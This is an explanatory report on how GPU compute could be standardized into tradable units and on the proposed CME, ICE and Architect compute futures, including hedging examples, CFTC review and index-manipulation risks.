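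China also has a national standard, GB/T 47514, *Distributed Computing—Compute Metering Methods*, which took effect on November 1, 2026. According to Li and colleagues, who relied on public summaries, it sets rules for measuring chips from their specifications and while they run, and for converting between different types. They group the standard with the government's statistics on total computing capacity, which count every processor by its peak speed in 32-bit calculations.

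These statistics can show which province has more capacity, but they are a poor guide to AI work because most of it uses fewer bits. A chip's 32-bit speed also depends on which formats count as 32-bit. The engineer Lockwood lists 67 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 in the ordinary 32-bit format and 495 trillion in TF32, a shortened format that Nvidia designed for AI. An official who accepted TF32 would rate the chip more than seven times as high.

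### Weighted scores

A chip's speed leaves out its memory and its connections, so several proposals combine them into one number, as 6fusion did for cloud servers. Li and colleagues give the formula of a unit that Kohlenberg proposed in May 2026 for a compute clearinghouse, an institution that would stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades:

score = (0.50 × GPU speed + 0.10 × CPU speed + 0.20 × memory + 0.20 × memory bandwidth) ÷ 1,192.5

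Speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s, memory is in GB and bandwidth is in GB per second. The divisor gives the H100 a score of 1. Another factor between 0 and 1 lowers the score of machines with less suitable memory or links. Dividing a rental price by the score gives a price per unit that buyers can compare across chips.

The formula adds numbers in different units, so each component's share of the score depends on its units as well as its weight. Bandwidth has a weight of 20% but supplies 670 of the H100's 1,192.5 points, because it is entered as 3,350 gigabytes per second. An H20 with the same CPU as the H100 scores 0.76. If bandwidth were entered in terabytes per second and the divisor adjusted to keep the H100 at 1, the H20 would score 0.20.

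Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their own unit, the D-PIN SCU, named after their project for sharing computing hardware across many buildings. They divide each figure by the H100's before weighting it:

score = 0.35 × speed + 0.20 × memory + 0.25 × memory bandwidth + 0.15 × link bandwidth + 0.05 × energy efficiency

Energy efficiency here means peak speed per watt. The weighted sum for the B200 is 0.35 × 2.28 + 0.20 × 2.40 + 0.25 × 2.39 + 0.15 × 2.00 + 0.05 × 1.59, or about 2.25. The MI300X scores 1.55, and its large memory contributes 0.48 of that even if the customer's model doesn't need that much.

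Adding the parts together assumes that a surplus of one resource makes up for a shortage of another, which is not true under the roofline rule. The MI308X, the version of the MI300X for China, scores 1.12 and so ranks above the H100, although it has less than a quarter of the H100's arithmetic speed. On a job limited by arithmetic, a customer who accepted MI308X-hours at that rate would get about a fifth of the work they had paid for.

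Changing the reference chip can also change the conversion rates. Li and colleagues prove that the ratios between chips stay the same if all five reference figures change by the same factor, but a real replacement would change them by different factors. If the B200 became the reference and the weights stayed the same, an MI300X would be worth 1.52 H100s instead of 1.55. The difference is small, but traders would face the same uncertainty as when the Baltic Exchange changes a reference vessel.

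The D-PIN unit also has corrections for conditions while a machine is running:

deliverable score = score from specifications × link factor × heat factor × fault factor × (1 − share already in use)

The link factor starts at 0.95 for eight fully connected chips and 0.50 for chips that communicate over the public internet. Eight fully connected H100s therefore count as 7.60 units. If heat slows them by 3% and other customers are using a quarter of the server, they count as 7.60 × 0.97 × 0.75, or 5.53. Regular communication tests update the link factor. On one server with eight H100s, messages of 1 MB traveled at 40% of the theoretical speed and messages of 2 GB at 93%, so even the link factor depends on the job.

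Li and colleagues tried the system on ten servers in Shanghai, which they rated at 59.5 units. About a third of that total comes from two H20 servers and one MI308X server, which they had not benchmarked and rated from specifications instead. As a result, the MI308X server counts as 8.50 units and the MI300X server as only 6.76. The MI300X is the faster of two otherwise similar chips, so the order cannot be right. The paper labels the total as a mixture of methods, but in a market that paid by the unit, a provider would earn more by leaving the weaker chip untested.

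A provider could also overstate its machines' performance, so the design includes random spot checks and penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable. The spot checks serve the same purpose as the Chicago Board of Trade's grain inspectors.

### Electricity and tokens

A unit can also measure the electricity a chip uses. Li and colleagues describe a proposal called COIL, whose unit is 20 kWh of certified computing, excluding idle time and cooling. At maximum power, a B200 (1,000 watts) uses that much in 20 hours and an H100 (700 watts) in 28.6 hours, so a B200-hour is worth 1.43 H100-hours. Electricity is easy to meter, but a provider with inefficient chips can sell more units for the same work, and a chip maker that halves the electricity a job needs also halves the number of units the job is worth.

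Customers who use AI models through a company's software interface usually pay for tokens. The link between the two prices is

cost per million tokens = hourly price of the hardware ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

Suppose a GPU costs $3.60 an hour. If it produces 10,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost 10 cents. With a larger model that produces only 1,000 tokens a second on the same GPU, a million tokens cost a dollar.

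NVIDIA's *Which cloud provider has the best GPU pricing for AI workloads?* (2026) argues that buyers should compare the cost per token, because hourly rates leave out performance, software and utilization. The point is fair, but it also favors NVIDIA, whose newest chips cost more per hour and less per token. SemiAnalysis's page on the *AMD Instinct MI300X* calls the chip's specifications static data and refers readers to continuous measurements for tokens per second and cost per million tokens.

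A token from a weak model is worth less than one from a strong model, so a token unit needs a quality standard. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, proposes a Standard Inference Token, which is one token from a model that scores at least 86% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), 67% on HumanEval (programming) and 92% on GSM8K (school mathematics). Xing took these levels from GPT-4 Turbo as of January 2024. A contract would cover a million such tokens and settle in cash against an index of several providers' prices. The index would weight providers by sales volume, with no provider counting for more than 30%, and would adjust each price for quality:

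adjusted price = provider's price × (standard model's score ÷ provider's model's score)

If a model scores 95 against a standard of 86 and costs $10 per million tokens, its price enters the index as $9.05. This adjustment is too weak if the score is a percentage on a test like MMLU. A perfect model would get a discount of only 14%, yet a strong model can cost many times as much as one that barely passes. If customers moved from cheap models to expensive ones, the formula would also treat most of that difference as an increase in the price of a standard token. The standard is also outdated, since today's leading models are far better than GPT-4 Turbo.

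Different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and one model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before an answer that another gives in fifty tokens. Xing says that customers care about response time, but the Standard Inference Token has no speed requirement.

Xing's simulations suggest that token futures could reduce the volatility of a company's computing costs by 62% to 78%. That result depends on the assumption that prices jump about three times a year. But the price of a million output tokens from models at the level of GPT-4 fell from about $60 in early 2023 to less than $1.50 in early 2025, and buyers rarely need protection from falling prices. Xing expects prices to rise as well as fall because of demand for AI, and suggests launching the futures in 2027 or 2028.

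The Shanghai Futures Exchange is already designing derivatives on AI tokens, according to a Reuters report cited in *Just like gold and oil, we'll soon be able to trade AI* (2026). An exchange could avoid adjusting for quality by specifying one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, much as CME Group specifies one chip. But companies could run that model at different precisions, and using fewer bits per number costs less. Unless the contract fixed the precision, buyers would tend to get the lowest quality that still qualified.

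### One B200-hour and one MI300X-hour

The table converts an hour on each chip into the proposed units. The price ratio uses composite indexes from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which were $3.68 an hour for the B200 and $2.82 for the H100 in April 2026. The H100 index stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026. SemiAnalysis has composite indexes only for the H100, A100 and B200.

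| Unit or measure | One H100-hour | One B200-hour | One MI300X-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hour of a named chip | 1 H100-hour | 1 B200-hour | 1 MI300X-hour |
| H100-equivalent | 1 | 2.28 | 1.32 |
| Standardized Compute Unit, if its coefficients follow peak speed | 1 | 2.28 | 1.32 |
| Degree of compute | 3.17 | 7.21 | 4.19 |
| Kohlenberg's score, with the same CPU | 1 | 2.33 | 1.48 |
| D-PIN unit, from specifications | 1 | 2.25 | 1.55 |
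| D-PIN unit, from tests | 1 | Not tested | 0.89 |
| COIL unit, at maximum power | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| Rental price relative to the H100 | 1 | 1.30 | No index |
| Standard Inference Token | Depends on model and software | Depends on model and software | Depends on model and software |

The B200 counts as 2.25 to 2.33 H100s, whether measured by peak speed or by the weighted scores. Nvidia raised the speed, memory, bandwidth and links by similar factors, 2.0 to 2.4, so the choice of weights hardly matters. The MI300X has 1.32 times the H100's speed but 2.4 times its memory, so its score depends on how much weight the formula gives memory. It did less work than an H100 in private tests by Li and colleagues.

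The B200's rental price is much lower than its specifications would suggest. Customers whose jobs cannot use the extra speed won't pay for it. The H100 was also scarce, and SemiAnalysis listed some H100 rentals as sold out from February to April 2026. Price ratios can change quickly. Semafor cites data from Ornn, a pricing startup that works with ICE, showing that H100 rents rose 63% in a single month.

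If a contract for 730 H100-equivalent hours let the seller deliver either chip at the peak-speed rate, then at the SemiAnalysis prices, 730 H100-hours would cost $2,059, while the 321 B200-hours that count as the same amount would cost $1,181. Every seller would deliver B200s, just as every seller in the corn example chose No. 3. The futures price would then follow the price of B200s, so the contract would be a poor hedge for a firm that needed H100s.

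Cash settlement would not remove the problem if the index mixed the two chips. A B200 at $3.68 an hour costs $1.62 per H100-equivalent hour, compared with $2.82 for an H100. An index that weighted the chips equally would be $2.22, and would fall as providers replaced H100s with B200s, even if neither chip's rent changed.

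## What do the GPU futures contracts specify?

CME Group's H100 and B200 futures contracts each settle against rental prices for the chip they are named after. CME Group (2026) announced the contracts on August 11 and planned to start trading on October 5. The CFTC was still reviewing them in early December, so CME has published the terms but trading has not begun.

### The terms of CME's contracts

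The H100 and B200 contracts have identical terms, which CME Group set out in a notice to traders.

| Term | Each contract |
|---|---|
| Size | 730 GPU-hours of the named chip |
| Price | Dollars and cents per GPU-hour |
| Smallest price change | 1 cent per GPU-hour, or $7.30 per contract |
| Expiry dates | Monthly, for 36 months ahead |
| Last trading day | Last business day of the contract month |
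| Settlement | In cash |
| Fees for non-members | $5.50 for an electronic trade, $1.35 at cash settlement |

Each contract covers 730 GPU hours, a twelfth of the 8,760 hours in a year. This size is the same every month, whereas the size of the PJM power contract depends on the number of peak days. A chip that runs continuously runs for 744 hours in March but only 672 in February, so a firm renting 100 chips around the clock would need 102 contracts for March and 92 for February.

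At $2.35 an hour, one contract covers $1,715.50 of rent, so even a small company can match its needs closely. Two parties may also trade privately, away from the exchange's public order book, if the trade is for at least five contracts and they report it within 15 minutes. Five contracts cover five GPUs for a month, or about $8,600 of rent at that price, so almost any business hedge would qualify and much of the trading could be private.

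A firm that wants to fix its rent for a year would buy twelve sets of contracts, one for each month. On the original schedule, the last contracts would have expired in September 2029.

### What the index measures

Silicon Data, rather than the notice, defines an H100 rental when it computes the index. According to CME Group's product page, the two indexes track hourly on-demand rents at "neoclouds" (specialist GPU rental companies) and exclude hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

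Brett Harrison, who runs a rival venture called Architect Financial Technologies, told Markets Media (2026) that "H100 hour" can mean several things. The chip may be the SXM version or the PCIe version, which plugs into a standard server slot and has a lower power limit. The rental may be spot or reserved, from a hyperscaler or a neocloud, and in the United States or Asia. These options give 16 possible combinations. CME's page specifies the type of provider and rental, but not the chip version or the country.

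Leaving out the hyperscalers makes the index more consistent. They charge about three times as much as specialist companies for on-demand H100s, so an index that included both would move whenever customers switched from one group to the other. But a company that rents from Amazon, or has a one-year reservation, would be hedging with a price it does not pay.

The notice gives a last trading day but no formula for the final price, which exchanges normally set in their rulebooks. Suppose the H100 index climbs steadily from $2.35 to $2.80 over a month, averaging about $2.58. A firm that rents by the hour all month pays about that average, so a contract that settled on the last day's value would pay it about 22 cents an hour too much. If rents fell instead, the firm would lose a similar amount. NYMEX's PJM power contracts avoid this mismatch by settling on the monthly average.

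Silicon Data also has closer ties to the compute market than PJM has to power trading. The trading firm DRW, one of Silicon Data's backers, plans to have three of its teams trade compute, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times and The Information. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, also runs Compute Exchange, a GPU marketplace. Neither tie shows that the index is wrong.

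### A hedge for 100 chips

Suppose a firm will rent 100 H100s for one month, or 73,000 GPU-hours at CME's 730 hours per chip. Its provider charges $2.40 an hour. The firm buys 100 futures contracts at $2.35. By the time the firm needs the chips, the index has risen to $2.80 and the firm's provider charges $3.00.

gain on the futures = ($2.80 − $2.35) × 73,000 = $32,850

extra rent = ($3.00 − $2.40) × 73,000 = $43,800

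The futures cover three quarters of the rent increase, and the firm pays the remaining $10,950. Its rent was 5 cents per GPU-hour above the futures price when it bought the contracts and 20 cents above by the end. The gap grew by 15 cents, which over 73,000 hours comes to $10,950. After the futures gain, the firm has paid $2.55 per GPU-hour instead of the planned $2.40. CME's fees add $685, or about one cent per GPU-hour.

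The hedge can also lose money when rents fall. If the index drops to $1.90 and the provider cuts its price only to $2.10, the firm loses $32,850 on the futures and saves $21,900 in rent, again leaving it $10,950 worse off than planned. The exchange collects futures losses daily, so the firm must also pay them before it has saved anything on rent.

Cash settlement does not provide any GPUs. If H100s are sold out, as SemiAnalysis found some were in early 2026, the firm receives its $32,850 but still has to find the chips.

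Cash-settled futures don't protect a company that owns GPUs against the risk that its chips sit idle. Suppose a provider with 100 H100s sells 100 contracts at $2.35 and the index falls to $1.90. If it rents out every hour at $1.90, it earns $138,700 in rent and $32,850 on the futures, for a total of $171,550, or $2.35 an hour. If customers take only 60% of the hours, the rent falls to $83,220 and the total to $116,070. Low demand tends to reduce both the hourly price and the number of hours rented, but the futures make up only for the lower price.

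### Rents on long contracts

The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis's composite H100 index stayed within an 11-cent range during those months, so it reflected little of the increase that a company renewing a reservation would have faced.

For 100 chips rented for a full year, the increase in the one-year price adds $569,400. A futures contract settled on the SemiAnalysis index would have paid at most 11 cents an hour per chip, or $96,360 in total. CME's contracts use a different index, but it also leaves out long reservations. CME's contracts should therefore work better for firms that rent by the hour from specialist companies than for large developers that reserve thousands of chips a year or more in advance.

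### When the chip in the contract gets old

CME plans to list contracts three years ahead, while a new generation of chips arrives roughly every 18 months, according to MoonRunner, a blogger quoted by Markets Media. Nvidia has already followed Blackwell, the B200's generation, with Vera Rubin.

Suppose a firm expects to rent B200s in 2028 and buys contracts for that year at $3.50 an hour. By then it has moved to a newer chip, and the B200's rent has dropped to $2.00 because the newer chip does the same work for less money. The firm loses $1,095 per contract, and nothing offsets that loss if the newer chip costs as much per hour as the firm expected.

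The index may also become less dependable. As providers retire H100s or commit them to long reservations, fewer on-demand rentals remain, and each one counts for more in the average. CME could list a contract on a newer chip at any time, but putting that chip into a contract people already hold would change what the contract is worth.

Old chips do not always lose value at the expected rate. The H100 was more than three years old when its one-year rent rose by 38%. In July 2026 Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used GPUs and reported growing demand for H100s and the older A100s. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that new software keeps increasing the output of installed chips, though he has an interest in persuading lenders that GPUs hold their value.

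Those lenders benefit from a contract tied to an ageing chip. A bank that has accepted 1,000 H100s as security for a loan worries about the same fall in rents that hurt the B200 renter. If the owner of the chips sells 1,000 contracts for each month of 2028 at $1.80 and the index is at $1.20 when they expire, the owner gains $438,000 a month, which can go towards repaying the loan. An index that switched to newer chips would not give the owner this protection.

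Owners and lenders therefore have good reason to sell contracts for distant months, but renters have less reason to buy them, because few know which chip they will want in three years. Traders who buy them instead would probably want a lower price. Jump Trading, another large trading firm, has built a team to make markets in the CME contracts, which means standing ready to buy and sell them.

### The rival contracts

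Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) announced in May 2026 that it would list futures based on the Ornn Compute Price Index. Ornn calculates the index from completed spot rentals of several kinds of GPU. Markets Media reports Ornn's claim that it is the first compute index built only from recorded transactions.

An index of completed deals can differ from one built on advertised prices. Suppose one provider advertises H100s at $3.00 and rents none, while another rents out all of its chips at $2.50. The average advertised price is $2.75, but every customer paid $2.50. But an index of deals can be distorted if it includes too few of them. If three customers pay $2.50 and a fourth urgently needs a chip and pays $4.00, a simple average rises to $2.88. Many of the largest rentals are arranged privately, outside trading platforms.

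In May 2026, Architect bought IMX Health, a small exchange that already had CFTC authorization. Architect plans to reopen it as the American Innovation Exchange, with futures, and later options, on chips from several manufacturers. Traders on any futures exchange must deposit margin to cover possible losses. Architect would set margin on a trader's compute, electricity and metals positions together. That would help a data center that sells GPU-hours and buys power, since its gains on one may offset its losses on the other.

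Architect also plans to connect futures to actual machines. In July it set up ComputeConnect with Compute Desk, a startup, to arrange exchanges for physical, in which a buyer and a seller of futures close their positions with each other and trade the real goods at the same time. The firm in the hedge example could find a provider that had sold 100 contracts. They might close the futures at $2.80 and agree on $3.00 an hour for 100 H100s in the right cluster. The firm gains 45 cents on the futures and pays $3.00, so it again ends up paying $2.55. The basis loss is unchanged, but the firm gets its chips. CME's fee table also lists a charge for exchanges for physical, but Architect is recruiting suppliers in advance.

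| Exchange | Source of the settlement price | Chips | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME Group | Silicon Data's daily indexes of on-demand neocloud rents | H100 and B200, in separate contracts | CFTC review extended |
| ICE | Ornn's index of completed spot rentals | Several major types | Announced, needs approval |
| Architect | Indexes from outside providers, with an option to arrange delivery | Several manufacturers and models | Exchange awaiting approval |

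Reports disagree about whether Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade on the outcomes of events, had already launched a compute product. Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected in August to a long review when Kalshi already offered a similar product. 东方财富网's *美AI算力期货市场推出遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, listed Kalshi in November among the companies that had only announced plans. The two accounts may refer to different products.

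Architect's existing business specializes in perpetual futures, which never expire. Because a perpetual has no final settlement to align its price with the index, its traders make regular funding payments to each other instead. When the perpetual trades above the index, buyers usually pay sellers, which discourages further buying. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reports that the center, a group linked to the crypto trading platform Hyperliquid, wants perpetuals allowed for compute. The center argues that a company with a continuing need for GPUs would not have to keep replacing expired contracts. It also wants contracts on the price of AI tokens.

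The price of a perpetual stays close to today's rent, while a contract for next March has its own price. A firm that buys the March contract knows now roughly what it will pay then. A perpetual protects the firm only against changes in the index from today on, and the firm cannot know in advance how much it will pay in funding. It also has to hold a position covering all the hours it still expects to rent, and reduce that position as it uses the hours.

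### The CFTC's review

In August the CFTC asked for public comments on compute derivatives, mainly because it doubted whether rental prices were open enough to be safe from manipulation. The request proposed no new rules (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026, *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*) and did not delay CME's contracts (Finance Magnates, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*).

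The CFTC delayed the contracts on September 21, telling CME that they raised "novel or complex" issues and that it would take 45 more days, until November 9. Carmen Li called the extra scrutiny normal for a new kind of market, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). The comment period closed on October 20.

The CFTC then asked CME to accept a second delay. In a letter of November 4, CME agreed to wait another 60 days on condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime, whether the CFTC had approved the contract or the exchange had certified it itself. US law lets an exchange certify a new contract by declaring that it meets the rules.

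The Financial Times reported that the extension would last at least 60 days from November 9 (to January 8, 2027) and that trading could begin in early 2027 at the soonest. The CFTC plans to hold more meetings with the companies that publish the indexes. In early December, CME's product page still listed the launch as "later this year", subject to regulatory review.

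## Is compute uniform enough for a futures market?

The CFTC is reviewing CME's contracts and has asked the public whether compute is suited to futures trading. Many futures contracts, including the first electricity futures, failed soon after exchanges introduced them, and economists have studied what those that lasted had in common.

### What makes a futures contract last

Most new contracts fail, as William Silber found in a 1981 study of products that US exchanges had introduced. Dennis Carlton surveyed the history of futures markets in 1984, in a paper the CFTC cites, and Deborah Black studied successes and failures in 1986. Their work suggests that a contract needs five conditions:

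- The goods are uniform enough for one price to serve many traders.
- Prices swing enough to make hedging worth its cost.
- The cash market is large, and its prices form in the open.
- No single buyer or seller can control the price.
- Hedgers have no good substitute. Sorghum growers, for example, can use the busy corn market because the two prices move together.

The first condition does not require identical goods. What matters is the correlation ρ between changes in the hedger's own price and changes in the futures price. The best possible hedge removes this share of the variance, a measure of how widely the hedger's costs swing:

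share of variance removed = ρ²

If the price a firm pays for compute has a correlation of 0.9 with the index, hedging removes 81% of the variance in that price, compared with only 25% at a correlation of 0.5. A firm that always pays $4 more than the index can hedge perfectly, because its price and the index change by the same amount.

### Uneven prices and volatile rents

Large price differences between cloud companies therefore do not rule out a contract. Specialist companies rent H100s for far less than Amazon. *AquiLLM* found that Amazon offered them only in servers of eight, for $55.04 an hour. A small firm could still hedge either price if the two rose and fell together.

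Not all H100 prices move together. One-year rents rose sharply over the winter of 2025–26 while SemiAnalysis's composite index barely moved. But *Compute as a Commodity*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Variant, reports early signs of standardization among smaller customers. CME's index tracks these customers' rentals, so a contract on one chip at specialist providers may be uniform enough for them.

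Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported a 63% jump in one month. If that is typical, compute easily meets the volatility condition, but SemiAnalysis's index stayed almost flat for nine months. Volatility can also disappear. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that an exchange delisted a bacon contract once prices had become predictable.

### A large market with few visible prices

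*(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026), by the finance economist Federico Bandi, estimates that the chips installed by the end of 2025 provided services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4% to 4.0% of US GDP. The CFTC quotes this estimate, but it covers all installed chips, including those that companies use for their own work, so the rental market must be smaller.

Much of that rental market is private. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to the newsletter *The Financialization of Compute*. Over 33 months that comes to about $30 billion. At 730 hours a month, it works out at

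$920 million ÷ (110,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $11.46 per GPU-hour

This is more than four times what specialist companies charge for an H100. The difference presumably reflects newer chips, and perhaps other services in the deal, but an index publisher could not tell how much each contributes. Hedging the whole deal would take 110,000 contracts of CME's size every month.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of how to power data centers, takes a more favorable view of the public market and describes the spot market for H100s as liquid. It values an idle GPU-hour at the spot price of $2.40, because an operator who could not earn that much from its own work would rent the chips out. That valuation is reasonable for a few chips, but an operator that suddenly offered 100,000 of them would push the price down.

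Supply is also concentrated, with the four largest cloud companies holding about 69% of H100s by Variant's estimate. Semafor describes compute as an oligopoly (a market with a few powerful sellers) whose members benefit from opaque pricing. A seller that charges each customer a different price has little reason to publish its prices. CME's index excludes the largest cloud companies, which keeps them from setting the settlement price directly but also makes the index depend on a smaller group of sellers.

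The remaining condition, the lack of a substitute for futures, holds for some hedgers but not others. A developer that needs 10,000 GPUs for two years can sign a reservation, which fixes the price and supplies the chips. A commenter on the essay *Intelligence Futures* points out that some AI companies build their own data centers, so they are both suppliers and customers. Higher rents make their own chips more valuable but raise the cost of any they still need to rent. Small renters have less choice, and a bank that has lent against GPUs has few other ways to insure itself against falling rents.

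### The Core Principle 3 test

The CFTC's request of August 21 raises similar doubts about fungibility and standardization, and also questions whether the cash market is liquid enough. The CFTC found that people had not yet agreed on whether the commodity is, for example, an hour on a B200 or a stated volume of tokens. It also understood that private agreements, which the parties tend not to disclose, account for most of the market's economic value.

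Under Core Principle 3 of the US law on regulated exchanges, an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". For a cash-settled contract, CFTC guidance asks for a full description of the goods and of how the exchange will calculate the final price. That price must be reliable, public, timely and acceptable to the trade, and it must come from a liquid market that is hard to manipulate.

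The CFTC asked whether any existing compute index passes, what it should do if none does, and whether an exchange should be able to settle a contract on data that the CFTC cannot observe or verify. In September, Nodal Exchange and the startup Compute Desk announced a rival contract. Li and colleagues report that its index follows international standards for benchmarks. Good governance makes an index more reliable, but it does not increase the number of trades in a market that has few.

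Another question was how far an index would have to adjust for quality. Futures trade on the Case-Shiller index of US house prices even though no two houses are alike, which is an encouraging precedent. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) proposes selling AI output by the kilobyte in quality grades and using a hedonic index, which estimates how much each feature adds to the price and subtracts that amount. If a fast network usually adds 40 cents an hour, a $2.90-an-hour rental with one counts as $2.50.

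A hedonic index bases its weights on the prices customers pay, so it avoids the arbitrary weights in scores that convert one chip's compute into another's. But it needs many recorded deals to estimate the value of each feature, and the value of a fast network can change from month to month. *The Graded Kilobyte* predicts that private forward contracts will come before futures, because inference is not yet fungible.

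CFTC chairman Michael Selig seems less inclined to wait for a mature cash market. According to GARP's *Can't Get Enough Compute* (2026), Selig told an advisory committee on August 20 that spot, forward and derivatives markets have historically emerged together with demand for scarce resources. Chicago's wheat grades and futures trading developed together, which supports this view.

### How a seller could move the index

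Some compute indexes rely on the hourly rates that cloud companies post, and those companies can change their rates at will. The CFTC asked whether anything would stop a company from changing its rates to profit from a futures position.

Suppose an index is the simple average of ten companies' posted H100 rates, all $2.40, on the last trading day. One company has bought 5,000 futures contracts. It raises its rate to $3.40 for that day, which lifts the index by 10 cents:

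gain on the futures = $0.10 × 730 × 5,000 = $365,000

If the company rents out 1,000 H100s on demand and every customer leaves for the day, it loses $57,600 (1,000 H100s × 24 hours × $2.40 per hour), but the manipulation earns it more than $300,000.

A different formula can make this unprofitable. If the contract settled on a 30-day average, one day's false rate would add only a thirtieth as much, or about $12,000, which is less than the lost rent. A median would not change if the other nine companies stayed at $2.40. The exchange could also limit position sizes. CME's notice to traders does not show which of these defenses its contracts would have.

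An index of completed deals excludes rates that nobody pays, but the company could rent chips to a friendly firm at $3.40 and secretly return the money. If such deals made up a tenth of the recorded volume, a volume-weighted index would again rise by 10 cents. The CFTC also worries that a seller could move its chips on or off a rental platform the index covers, or refuse to trade while the publisher is collecting prices. The agency asked whether exchanges should have to share information with every platform and provider that supplies data to an index.

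Futures could even make the cash market less transparent. A company that now posts its rates might stop if it feared an investigation, or if its rates helped customers hedge against it. The CFTC asked whether a listed contract would change companies' incentives to publish prices.

### Replies and the Kalshi complaint

The CFTC had received more than 100 replies by late October (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Ornn, the company behind ICE's index, wanted the CFTC to apply existing law through general principles (Lai, 2026, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*). It argued that this would let well-designed contracts develop while keeping the protections against manipulation. Ornn's business depends on such contracts, so its position was to be expected.

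The Hyperliquid Policy Center, which also wants compute futures, supported case-by-case review but asked for standards on settlement benchmarks, market surveillance and risk controls (Srinivasan, 2026, *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals*).

Outside the comment file, Transformer raised an objection that concerns the financial system more than the unit. AI companies and data centers already carry a lot of debt, and futures that go wrong could pass their losses on to other investors. That risk would remain even if GPU-hours were perfectly uniform.

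CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained that Kalshi already offered a similar product, and he appears to be right. The Block's *Crypto-style derivatives reach AI compute ahead of planned CME and ICE futures* (2026) reported in July that Kalshi's contracts on GPU prices were trading and that Architect's offshore exchange already listed GPU perpetuals. Fortune (2026) reported on August 12 that Kalshi was listing wagers on five types of chip.

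Kalshi's contracts do differ from CME's. A typical Kalshi contract pays a fixed amount if an event happens, for example $1 if the H100 rent ends the month above $2.50. It pays the same whether the rent reaches $2.51 or $4.00, so it is an imprecise hedge. But like CME's contracts, it needs a trustworthy rental price, and near $2.50 a one-cent change decides whether the holder gets $1 or nothing. Kalshi's exchange is also subject to Core Principle 3, so it is hard to see why the quality of rental data should delay only CME's contracts.

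### What a futures price reveals

Bandi argues that the price of compute reflects both supply, including the cost of chips, energy and data centers, and demand, including the value of training and running models. In a passage the CFTC quotes, Bandi writes that futures would let markets "aggregate and reveal information about the future of the AI economy".

A futures price for compute can carry such information because, as with electricity, storage does not tie it to today's price. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.40 an hour today, and everyone learns that several large data centers will open late. If they now expect rents of $4.00 in March, the March futures price rises to about that level. Today's rent can stay at $2.40, because nobody can save today's hours for March. With wheat, traders would buy and store grain until today's price rose too.

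The futures price of compute is therefore roughly

futures price = expected future rent + payment for risk

Bandi cites Bessembinder and Lemmon's model of power prices, in which occasional price spikes make buyers willing to pay more than the expected price. Compute customers may behave the same way because, as the commenter on *Intelligence Futures* argues, an AI company knows the minimum it will need but might need ten times more. If so, anyone who read the futures price as a forecast would overestimate the rent.

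The age of the chip also lowers the price for distant months. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026), a paper on the pricing of reserved GPU time, assumes that a chip whose successor is already on sale loses value at 25% a year. If the other costs of holding a reservation cancel out, this gives

forward price = today's rent × e^(−0.25 × years)

With a rent of $2.40, the futures price is $1.87 for delivery in one year and $1.46 for delivery in two. That two-year price would be consistent with a thriving AI industry. If the two-year contract instead traded at $2.00, the extra 54 cents would suggest that traders expected a shortage or were paying to avoid the risk of one. The price would not show whether they feared late data centers or expected more valuable AI.

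Spot and futures prices can converge when the contract expires, even though compute cannot be stored. *On the spot-futures no-arbitrage relations in commodity markets* (2015) derives this convergence for any commodity, storable or not.

### Delivering GPU time

With physical delivery, the exchange would not need an index, and the buyer would get chips as well as money. Parts of such a market already exist. The *Defaultable-Commodity Framework* paper cites reservations on Compute Exchange and Amazon's reservations of GPUs for future dates, which customers can transfer only in part. In 2025 the trading company OneChronos and the auction-design firm Auctionomics were planning a spot market in GPU time, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025). Kelly Littlepage, OneChronos's chief executive, argued that it would turn every buyer into a potential reseller. That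 would also weaken the largest sellers' hold on the market.

A transferable reservation of compute for March works somewhat like a grain receipt. If March futures cost more than the reservation, a trader can profit by selling futures, buying the reservation and delivering it. This links futures prices to reservation prices, though not to today's hourly rent. If customers cannot resell their reservations, traders cannot do this, and the two prices can diverge.

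The buyer of a reservation also depends on the provider to stay in business. The *Defaultable-Commodity Framework* paper splits the value of a reservation into three parts. Leaving out interest and the link between rents and bankruptcies, these are

value = chance of survival × value of the hours + expected refund − expected cost of outages

A reservation for hours worth $2.00 is worth $1.89 if the provider has a 5% chance of failing before delivering them, a failed provider refunds a fifth of the price, and outages cost 3 cents on average ($1.90 + $0.02 − $0.03). Some former cryptocurrency miners that moved into computing have failed. The risk of failure grows as chips age, because older chips earn less and provide less security for the provider's loans. A clearing house could not assume that failures would be independent. *Pricing Portfolios of Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) warns that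 one shock to funding, data centers or regulation could bring down several providers at once.

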